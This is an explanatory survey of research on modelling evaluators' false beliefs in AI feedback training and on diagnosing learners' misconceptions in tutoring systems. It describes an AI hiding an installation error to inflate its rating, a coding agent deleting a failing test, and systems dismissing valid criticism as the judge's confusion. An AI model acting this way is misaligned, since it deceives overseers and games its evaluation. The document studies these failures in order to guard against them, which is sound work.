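Suppose training produces a policy that is worse than the best policy but looks better to the judge. Lang and colleagues proved that, if each record fully determines what the judge sees of it, this policy must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the judge overestimates the AI's work by more than they would under the best policy, as when the AI hides the installation error.

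The other is overjustification, in which the AI gives up value to stop the judge underestimating it. For example, a program might print nothing when an installation succeeds. If the judge suspects that no output means the AI skipped the job, the AI may learn to print a long log that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

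They tested two installation tasks with simulated judges, first training at face value and then with the judge's beliefs taken into account.

| Task | What the judge thinks when the log doesn't mention the package | Trained at face value | Trained with the judge's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs openly | Skips the installation (best) |
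| NumPy | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs with the normal log (best) |
| NumPy | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with the long log | Installs with the normal log (best) |

Modelling the judge's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases, and training on the ratings at face value gave it in none. Modelling failed in the first row because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the judge's choices don't determine a separate value for each outcome. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the right answer there to luck. They also constructed a case in which knowing the judge's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement, because some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than taking the ratings at face value.

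### What the judge believes about features

Lang and colleagues described a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that judges think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. If feature $f$ has weight $w_f$ for the judge, then

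$$\text{true value} = \sum_f t_f\, w_f \qquad\qquad \text{rating} = \sum_f b_f\, w_f$$

where $t_f$ is how strongly the feature is present and $b_f$ is how strongly the judge believes it is. A human belief model consists of the list of features, the true strengths, the believed strengths and any restrictions on the weights. The system knows all of these and has to infer the weights.

In one example, a judge rates four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. None of the ratings depends on how the judge weighs security holes, so a system could infer that the judge likes them. Adding a fifth block, in which the judge notices a hole, fixes this. Suppose, with invented ratings, that the judge gives 3 to the valid code with the missed hole and −2 to otherwise similar code with the hole they noticed. The hole must then have a weight of −5, so the system can use the judge's own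 values to correct the first rating from 3 to −2.

Some ambiguity remains if changing the weights could alter the true value of some record without changing any rating. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such change is possible. A model is complete if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the judge has believed they saw. This condition requires the judge to sometimes believe they see each kind of fault that matters. A false alarm is enough, provided the system correctly identifies it as false, because it still reveals how much the judge dislikes the fault.

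Restrictions on the weights can make up for missing ratings. In another example, a system can infer how much a child likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons from her ratings of four stories. Three stories are enough if the system already knows that her weight for scariness is the negative of her weight for moral lessons.

### Covering a belief model nobody knows

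No developer has a list of the features a judge uses, so Lang and Forré ask when another belief model can replace the judge's. Model A covers model B if, for every set of weights B allows, A has weights that give the same true value to every record and the same rating to everything the judge sees. If a model that covers the judge's is also complete, any of its weights that fit the ratings give the right values, even though its features may differ from the judge's. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

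They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The judge looks from below, so can't tell the upper row from the lower one, and cares only about the relative positions of the hand and button. A model that tracks every exact position covers the judge's simpler one, but it also allows the judge to value a button press in one position at 1 and its mirror image at −1. These values would cancel out in every rating. Requiring mirror images to have the same value removes this ambiguity and still covers the judge's model.

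For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as the list of features. The method has three steps:

1. Feed the model what the judge saw, adapting the model so that it understands this roughly as the judge did.
2. Find weights on its internal activity that predict the judge's ratings.
3. Apply the same weights to the activity of the unadapted model when it reads the complete record.

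For the hidden installation failure, the system would learn from reports how much the judge values success and honesty. It would then score the full record, which includes the suppressed error.

This assumes that simple weighted sums of the model's activity can reproduce human concepts. Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders, which extract features that people can interpret from a model's activity in roughly this way. They consider the first step the most precarious. If the judge lacks only information, the developers can withhold that information from the model. If the judge also lacks skill, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. But a model told to imitate a judge might change only what it writes, and its internal activity might still distinguish true statements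 from false ones.

Nobody has yet shown that the full method works. Lang and colleagues' four cases used exact beliefs and simulated judges. The 2025 paper proves its results mathematically and illustrates them with small examples. Lang and Forré call the foundation-model proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work.

### Mistakes about what happens next

A judge can also see exactly what an AI did and be wrong about where it will lead. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a judge who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and compares two clips of it moving on a grid. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left edge. In clip B, it takes two steps another way. The judge prefers A because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. A system that has an accurate model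 of the grid, and treats the judge's beliefs about the grid as accurate too, will infer that the judge wants the robot at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by the rewards it contains plus the judge's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, and the judge thinks A leaves the robot in a position worth 9 and B in one worth 7. The scores are 8 and 5, so the judge picks A. The false belief affects $V$ but not $r$. Comparing clips that end in the same place helps separate the two, because $V$ then cancels out.

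They proved that, under two assumptions, if $r$ and $V$ fit all the judge's preferences between clips, then $r$ ranks outcomes as the judge does. The first assumption is that some reward function can express what the judge wants. The second is that the judge compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the future in which the effects of any clip eventually fade. A judge who thinks a mistake could do permanent damage would violate the second assumption. The method also relies on the judge seeing the clip correctly, so it would not expose the hidden installation failure.

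Another approach is to ask judges only for what they can reliably provide. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) evaluates AI systems on tasks too broad for any single expert. It uses complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. This method doesn't require a model of experts' false beliefs, but experts still have to be right about what they rule out.

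### Goals that rest on false expectations

People can also mislead a machine before it acts, by describing a goal in a way that would work only if what they believe about the machine were true. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea leaves but doesn't mention them, and suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to get them. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot ignores the plan, it may make the tea with the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

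Instead, the robot works out what the user thinks the plan would achieve. The user believes it would end with tea made from good leaves and a ladder that the robot has used. The real goal must be part of that imagined result. If the robot can achieve that whole result another way, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, starting with the questions it expects to be most useful.

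The robot estimates whether the user cares about a fact by checking whether that fact would explain the length of the plan. Suppose the plan has nine steps, and the user knows that plain tea takes five. If the user thinks tea with good leaves would take nine, wanting good leaves explains the four extra steps. The method gives each fact a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps left unexplained, so good leaves get 1 and a fact that explains none of the extra steps gets about 0.02. The robot's questions have to be specific, because a user asked "Is tea all you want?" would just repeat the request.

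In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. The table shows the combined results for the five problems in each group.

| Type of problem | Facts the robot could ask about | Questions asked, on average | Problems needing no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 26.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Driverlog | 117 | 14.1 | 4 of 5 |
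| Elevator | 123 | 20.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Logistics | 62 | 30.9 | 2 of 5 |
| Rover | 267 | 29.3 | 4 of 5 |

A robot using the method asked roughly a fifth as many questions as one that asked about every fact. Most of the reduction came from the 13 problems where the robot could achieve everything the user had imagined. When it did have to ask, it sometimes asked about nearly every fact. The users were simulated and always answered correctly, and the robot knew exactly what they believed about it. A real robot would have to infer those beliefs first.

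Mechergui and Sreedharan extended the idea to reward functions in *Expectation Alignment* (2024). In their example, a user wants a robot to reach a safe state but has mixed up the switches that lead to the safe and unsafe states. The robot earns its reward for pressing a switch, so any reward function that looks right to the user makes it press the wrong one. A reward for being in the safe state would avoid this problem, but the example still shows why a robot may do better to infer the outcome the user expected than to look for the user's "true" reward function.

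The new method assumes that the user chose a reward function that would work if their beliefs were right. Any place the robot would always visit if those beliefs were right might be a goal, and any place it would never visit might be forbidden. The robot looks for a route that visits every possible goal and avoids every place that might be forbidden, and it asks questions only if it can't find one. On five kinds of grid problem, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of grid. A robot using a simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, asked no questions but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method guarantees no violations if the robot knows what the user believes.

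People may also have false beliefs about what a robot has already learned. Someone trying to teach a robot their preferences will choose different actions if they think it already understands those preferences. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues model the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs. They report better alignment in two simulated tasks than with earlier methods, which assume the person knows what the robot believes.

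### Explaining away criticism

A system that can treat ratings as mistakes might dismiss correct criticism. Suppose a coding agent gets a program to pass its tests by deleting the one that failed, and the judge gives it a low rating. The judge may understand what happened and object to it, or they may not mind the deletion but wrongly believe that it broke the program. Both explanations fit the rating, but accepting the second would let the agent go on deleting tests.

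The mathematics doesn't rule this out. Lang and Forré point out that many belief models can fit the same ratings, including a trivial one with "goodness" as its only feature. A developer could use this trivial model to reconcile any ratings with any values they would like to find behind them, by assuming that the judge misperceived how good each record was. It is the counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that can turn any goal into any behaviour.

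Lang and Forré's framework limits the danger because the assumed beliefs depend on what the judge saw, not on the rating they gave, so the system can't assume the judge was confused just because the rating is unwelcome. But the assumed beliefs can still be consistently wrong. In the installation example, a wrong guess about the judge's trust led the system to infer that a judge who disliked deception liked it. Developers could also keep adjusting the belief model until it produced values they liked, so they should settle it before they see the ratings, using separate evidence such as judges' answers about what they think happened.

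Taking every rating at face value is also risky, because the judge may be mistaken. For example, a judge who expects bad work may see faults that aren't there. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines how evaluators' existing beliefs about an AI system can bias their judgments of it.

The most direct test is to give the judge the missing facts and ask for a new rating. If the judge disliked the deletion only because they thought it broke the program, showing them that the program works should raise the rating. If the rating stays low, the criticism stands. Someone other than the agent should choose what to show, since the agent could mislead the judge again. Judges can't recheck everything, and Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

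Developers could use the expensive ratings mainly to check reinterpretations that favour the AI. In the installation example, modelling the judge's beliefs lowered the score for a hidden failure, but in the deleted test example it could raise the score for something the judge had criticised. A system could be allowed to lower a score based on its belief model alone, but required to get confirmation from a better-informed judge before raising one. This would sometimes deny the AI credit for good work, such as a correct proof that the judge couldn't follow.

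## Deciding what to do with a diagnosis

A tutor who sees a pupil write 33 for 50 − 23 can assign a 76% probability to the smaller-from-larger bug and 24% to 0 − N = N. The tutor could correct the likelier bug, teach borrowing again from the start, set another sum, give the right answer so the pupil can move on, or do nothing. The best choice depends on how much each response helps if the diagnosis is right and how much harm it does if it is wrong.

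### Comparing the responses

Suppose we measure the benefit of a response as the minutes of later practice it saves, minus the minutes it takes. The numbers below are invented. Correcting the right bug saves 10 minutes. Correcting the wrong one loses 6, because the pupil sits through an explanation of a mistake they don't make and may start to doubt a step they were doing correctly. The extra sum, 81 − 38, takes a minute and shows which of the two bugs the pupil has. The table ignores slips.

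| Response | If smaller-from-larger (76%) | If 0 − N = N (24%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct smaller-from-larger | 10 | −6 | 6.2 |
| Correct 0 − N = N | −6 | 10 | −2.2 |
| Reteach borrowing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask 81 − 38, then correct the bug it reveals | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Supply the answer, 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is the best choice here. Immediately correcting the more likely bug is only slightly better than reteaching, and would be worse if the probability of that bug fell below 75%. Correcting would be better than asking only if the probability were above about 94%, or above 97.5% if a wrong correction wasted 30 minutes instead of 6. Doing nothing would be best if the 33 was almost certainly a slip, since every other response would then waste the pupil's time.

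The ranking assumes that correcting the right bug helps more than reteaching. If both saved 6 minutes, the tutor would have no use for the diagnosis. Reteaching works whichever bug the pupil has, so it would be the best choice unless the tutor were certain of the bug.

### Whether diagnosis improves teaching

PIXIE, a tutoring program for school algebra, could respond to an error in two ways. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) gives the example of a pupil who solves 7x = 2 × 2 and gets x = 4. In what the paper calls model-based remediation, PIXIE tells the pupil not to divide only one side by 7, then works through the problem correctly. In reteaching, it shows only the correct working, which ends in x = 4/7.

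*Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compared two ways of correcting students' errors, in three studies with human tutors. Some tutors identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, while others ignored the error and explained the right procedure. A control group got no help. Both treatments worked better than none, but neither worked better than the other. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that when the teaching is mainly about rules and procedures, a conventional teaching program would do as well as one that diagnoses errors.

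Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, reached a different conclusion with SUMIT, an arithmetic program that checks each digit as a child types it. He split a class of nine-year-olds into two groups of 11, matched on a written subtraction test. Each child then had two 30-minute sessions with SUMIT and took an equivalent test. One group's version gave the likely cause of each error, such as by reminding the child to add in the carried 1. The other group's version displayed "Bad luck, please try again", and explained the correct method after three errors on a sum. Neither version let a child continue until the digit was right.

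The average score rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. The number of bugs did fall significantly more with diagnosis, in an analysis that left out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 at the start. Most of the gain came from a few weak pupils. One pupil's score went from 5 to 30, which alone raised the average of an 11-child group by more than two points. The children given a diagnosis were also told what to do next. A reminder to add the carried 1 might have helped even a child who had no idea what had gone wrong.

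Nicolson offered four reasons why SUMIT might have shown an effect where the algebra studies had not:

- Only the diagnosis differed between his groups, whereas differences between human tutors could have hidden an effect in algebra.
- He had designed SUMIT's messages around mistakes collected from earlier users.
- The messages were brief, while the algebra tutors' explanations of errors were long and left less time for the correct method.
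- Diagnosis may matter mainly for weaker pupils. Abler ones often slip, and can find the cause themselves once they know the answer is wrong.

The last explanation may not hold for other ways of teaching with errors. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026), a study of a logic tutor, found that "buggy" problems helped learners with more prior knowledge, while guided ones helped those with less. Working on a faulty example differs from being told about one's own error, and may demand more of the learner.

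Shute reviewed the field in *SMART* (1995), found studies on both sides, and called the evidence equivocal. Selent's *Creating Systems and Applying Large-Scale Methods to Improve Student Remediation* (2017) reports three larger randomised trials in ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. A program worked out the faulty process behind each common wrong answer, and pupils who gave that answer saw a message about that process. In the first trial, messages of about seven words reduced pupils' use of hints but did not improve their learning. Selent then tried longer text that explained the correction, and videos of 20 to 30 seconds, on equations such as b + 9 = −18. Pupils finished when they got three problems right in a row, and the analysis left out those who did this without any tutoring.

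| | Text trial, no messages | Text trial, messages | Video trial, no videos | Video trial, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils analysed | 104 | 118 | 328 | 321 |
| Finished the set | 64% | 68% | 88% | 86% |
| Problems needed to finish | 6.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Right on the problem after their first error | 79% | 74% | 71% | 71% |

(The last two rows cover only pupils who finished.)

None of these differences was significant. The video trial was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely, though it could have missed an improvement of up to about 7 percentage points in the last row. The messages also covered only 58% of errors in the text trial and 77% in the video trial.

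Another of Selent's findings may explain why the messages did so little. Pupils who gave the most common wrong answers often corrected themselves quickly and made no more mistakes, while those who gave rarer ones tended to struggle over several problems. A system that learns from common errors is therefore best at diagnosing the pupils who least need it. For many of them, being told that their answer is wrong may be enough.

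Feedback can also be better targeted without teaching students more. In *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, Jin, Dass and Goel (2026) gave an AI coach called Ivy an instructor's notes on the false belief behind each wrong answer to nine quiz questions. With the notes, raters' scores for its feedback, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.95 to 1.50 for addressing the specific misconception and from 0.47 to 1.32 for giving a clear next step. Its factual accuracy did not change significantly. Nobody tested whether students learned more from the improved feedback, and Selent's results are a reason not to assume they would.

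### How much diagnosis a tutor needs

In 1990, the tutoring researcher John Self argued that a tutor needs only as much of a student model as it will use. A lecture from EPFL, a Swiss university, attributes to him the maxim "Don't diagnose what you can't treat" and explains that distinguishing two states of a learner is worthwhile only if the tutor would respond to them differently. If a tutor would reteach borrowing for either subtraction bug, setting 81 − 38 to find out which one the pupil has wastes time.

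Shute's own system, a statistics tutor, is a practical compromise of this kind. Its model of the student is about as detailed as the set of lessons the tutor chooses between. It estimates how well the student has mastered each item in the curriculum, rather than trying to list every faulty procedure. If an item is below the required level, the tutor sends the student back to where it teaches that item.

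The reply to Self is that some errors persist unless the tutor addresses their cause. Sleeman suggested in 1984 that a pupil who sees 3x = 6 become x = 6/3 could infer that the rule is to divide the right-hand number by the left-hand one, or to divide the larger by the smaller. Reteaching with 4x = 8 would strengthen both rules. A tutor who knows that the pupil follows the second rule can choose 6x = 3, where that rule gives 2 instead of the correct 1/2. Sleeman thought that a faulty rule might never disappear completely, particularly if the pupil went some time without seeing a counterexample.

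This was a hypothesis rather than a measured result, and Selent's pupils rarely made the same mistake twice. But those pupils found out immediately when an answer was wrong, while a pupil who practises a faulty rule on paper may go uncorrected for days.

The reply also fits Self's maxim, because here the diagnosis changes the treatment. PIXIE is another example. When a pupil repeatedly added before multiplying in algebra, the program switched to plain arithmetic and set 2 × 3 + 4, and the pupil answered 14. PIXIE corrected this, gave three more sums, and returned to algebra after the pupil got all three right. Reteaching only the algebra might have left the arithmetic error in place.

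### Correcting the knowledge behind an action

The same choice arises when an AI system helps someone with a practical task. Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, imagine a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. An assistant could correct only the action by telling the cook to use a pot. If it explained how pressure builds up inside the shell, the cook would also have a reason to pierce a potato before microwaving it.

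Their system, SENSEI, compares a learner's plan with an expert's. It stores the expert's knowledge as separate blocks of code, each describing the objects in the task or what an action requires and does. One neural network predicts which blocks the learner has wrong. Another predicts the learner's version of each block, such as one in which the sugar and salt have swapped places. The system can then tell the learner what to correct.

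Hiranaka and colleagues trained SENSEI on simulated learners with one misconception each and tested it on learners with two or three. They also tested a crude method that, at each step of the plan, picked at random from the blocks that had been wrong in the training data. Over a whole plan, this method flagged nearly every real fault, but also many things the learner already knew. It resembles reteaching everything learners commonly get wrong.

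| Task | Faults SENSEI corrected | SENSEI's corrections that were right and needed | Faults the crude method corrected | Its corrections that were right and needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making breakfast | 76% | 66% | 88% | 20% |
| Cooking soup in a game | 83% | 65% | 93% | 31% |
| Operating a planetary rover | 73% | 46% | 94% | 17% |

The diagnosis mainly saved the learner from unnecessary advice, but it missed some faults. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed fault matters more if it could cause an explosion, while needless advice matters more if the learner is in a hurry or may stop listening. GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, corrected at most 10% of the faults, though newer language models could do better.

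Twenty people then played the soup game. The researchers created two gaps in each person's knowledge by withholding instructions, such as how to open a locked door. After each person's first attempt, SENSEI gave advice and the person tried again. SENSEI correctly identified and addressed 90% of the gaps, but only 56% of its corrections were right and needed. People reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones per session, and rated SENSEI's helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5. The overlap between their steps and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844, where 1 is a perfect match.

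Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the study had no group that tried again without advice. The players also lacked information, and missing information is easier to fix than a false belief because there is nothing to unlearn. The study is therefore better evidence that SENSEI can find gaps in knowledge than that it can change people's minds.

### When a request seems to rest on a mistake

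One of SENSEI's simulated cooks mistakes the sugar for salt and seasons an omelette with it. Someone who likes sweet omelettes would do the same. SENSEI cannot represent that possibility, because it assumes that the learner and the expert want the same breakfast.

Suppose a person tells a kitchen assistant to season an omelette from the left-hand jar, which the assistant believes holds sugar. The assistant could follow the instruction, ask what the person wants, tell them what is in the jar, or silently use salt.

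| Response | If the person thinks the jar holds salt | If the person wants a sweet omelette |
|---|---|---|
| Do as told | They get a sweet omelette they didn't want | They get what they wanted |
| Ask "Sweet or salty?" | They get salt, but may reach for the same jar tomorrow | They get what they wanted |
| Say that the jar holds sugar, and wait | They choose salt and know which jar is which | They say to go ahead |
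| Silently use salt | They get salt, but may reach for the same jar tomorrow | They get a salty omelette and don't know why |

Informing has an advantage over asking here because it corrects the belief and leaves the choice to the person, so the assistant doesn't have to guess the goal. It also lets the person correct the assistant if it is wrong, for example by saying that they refilled the jar with salt yesterday. Asking is better when the fact alone wouldn't show the person what to do, or when the assistant can't tell which of several false beliefs might explain the request. In either case, the assistant should wait for a reply before doing something it can't undo, such as seasoning an egg. If the action is easy to reverse, it can do as asked and mention the problem afterwards.

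Silent substitution works only if the assistant is right about both the world and the person. If it is 90% sure the jar holds sugar and, independently, 90% sure the person wants salt, the chance that both are true is 81%. The person also loses the opportunity to object. If they eat the omelette without complaint, the assistant may take that as evidence that it guessed correctly.

An assistant can reasonably act first when there is no time to discuss the mistake, as when someone is about to put an egg in the microwave. It can explain immediately afterwards what it did and why. It may also supply what the person seems to want when the mistake is obvious and trivial, such as a misspelled street name in a request for directions, provided it shows the name it used.

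### Unusual preferences and the right to object

Suppose 1,000 people point to the sugar jar, of whom 950 think it holds salt and 50 want sugar. An assistant that always used salt would be right 95% of the time. But that average doesn't show that the errors would fall on the same 50 people every morning, and that none of them could get a sweet omelette by asking for one.

An observer is more likely to explain a preference as a mistake if the preference is rare, because its prior probability is lower. The goal of cooking an omelette isn't given, as it is on a worksheet, so calling the sugar an error requires a normative assumption about what people want from it. Hiranaka and colleagues warn that their own system could likewise penalise valid strategies that differ from the expert's, and that attributing misconceptions to learners who don't have them could frustrate them or damage their confidence.

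A person can contest a diagnosis only if they know what it is. PIXIE shows the pupil the faulty working it has inferred and asks whether they did something similar. If the pupil says no, PIXIE drops the diagnosis and reteaches the problem. The pupil can therefore reject a wrong diagnosis without having to prove it wrong, and still get useful help.

But a pupil who says "no" may be objecting to how the program has described the error. Moore and Sleeman report a pupil who went straight from 7x = 6 to x = 7/6. The pupil rejected PIXIE's version, which was the same except for an extra line, 7x/7 = 7/6. When several diagnoses fitted, PIXIE could show up to three, but the pupil then had to read a lot and choose between workings that might all look unfamiliar.

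How much weight an objection should carry depends on what the person disputes. If they say "I know it's sugar", the assistant should use the sugar and remember the answer so that it doesn't ask again. If they say "No, that's salt", they are disagreeing about a fact, which they can check by tasting. An assistant that treated either reply as further evidence of confusion would leave the person no way to correct it. Where a diagnosis affects something more important, such as a pupil's grade, the person also needs someone other than the system to hear the objection. Hiranaka and colleagues recommend using systems like theirs to support learners, not to evaluate them autonomously.
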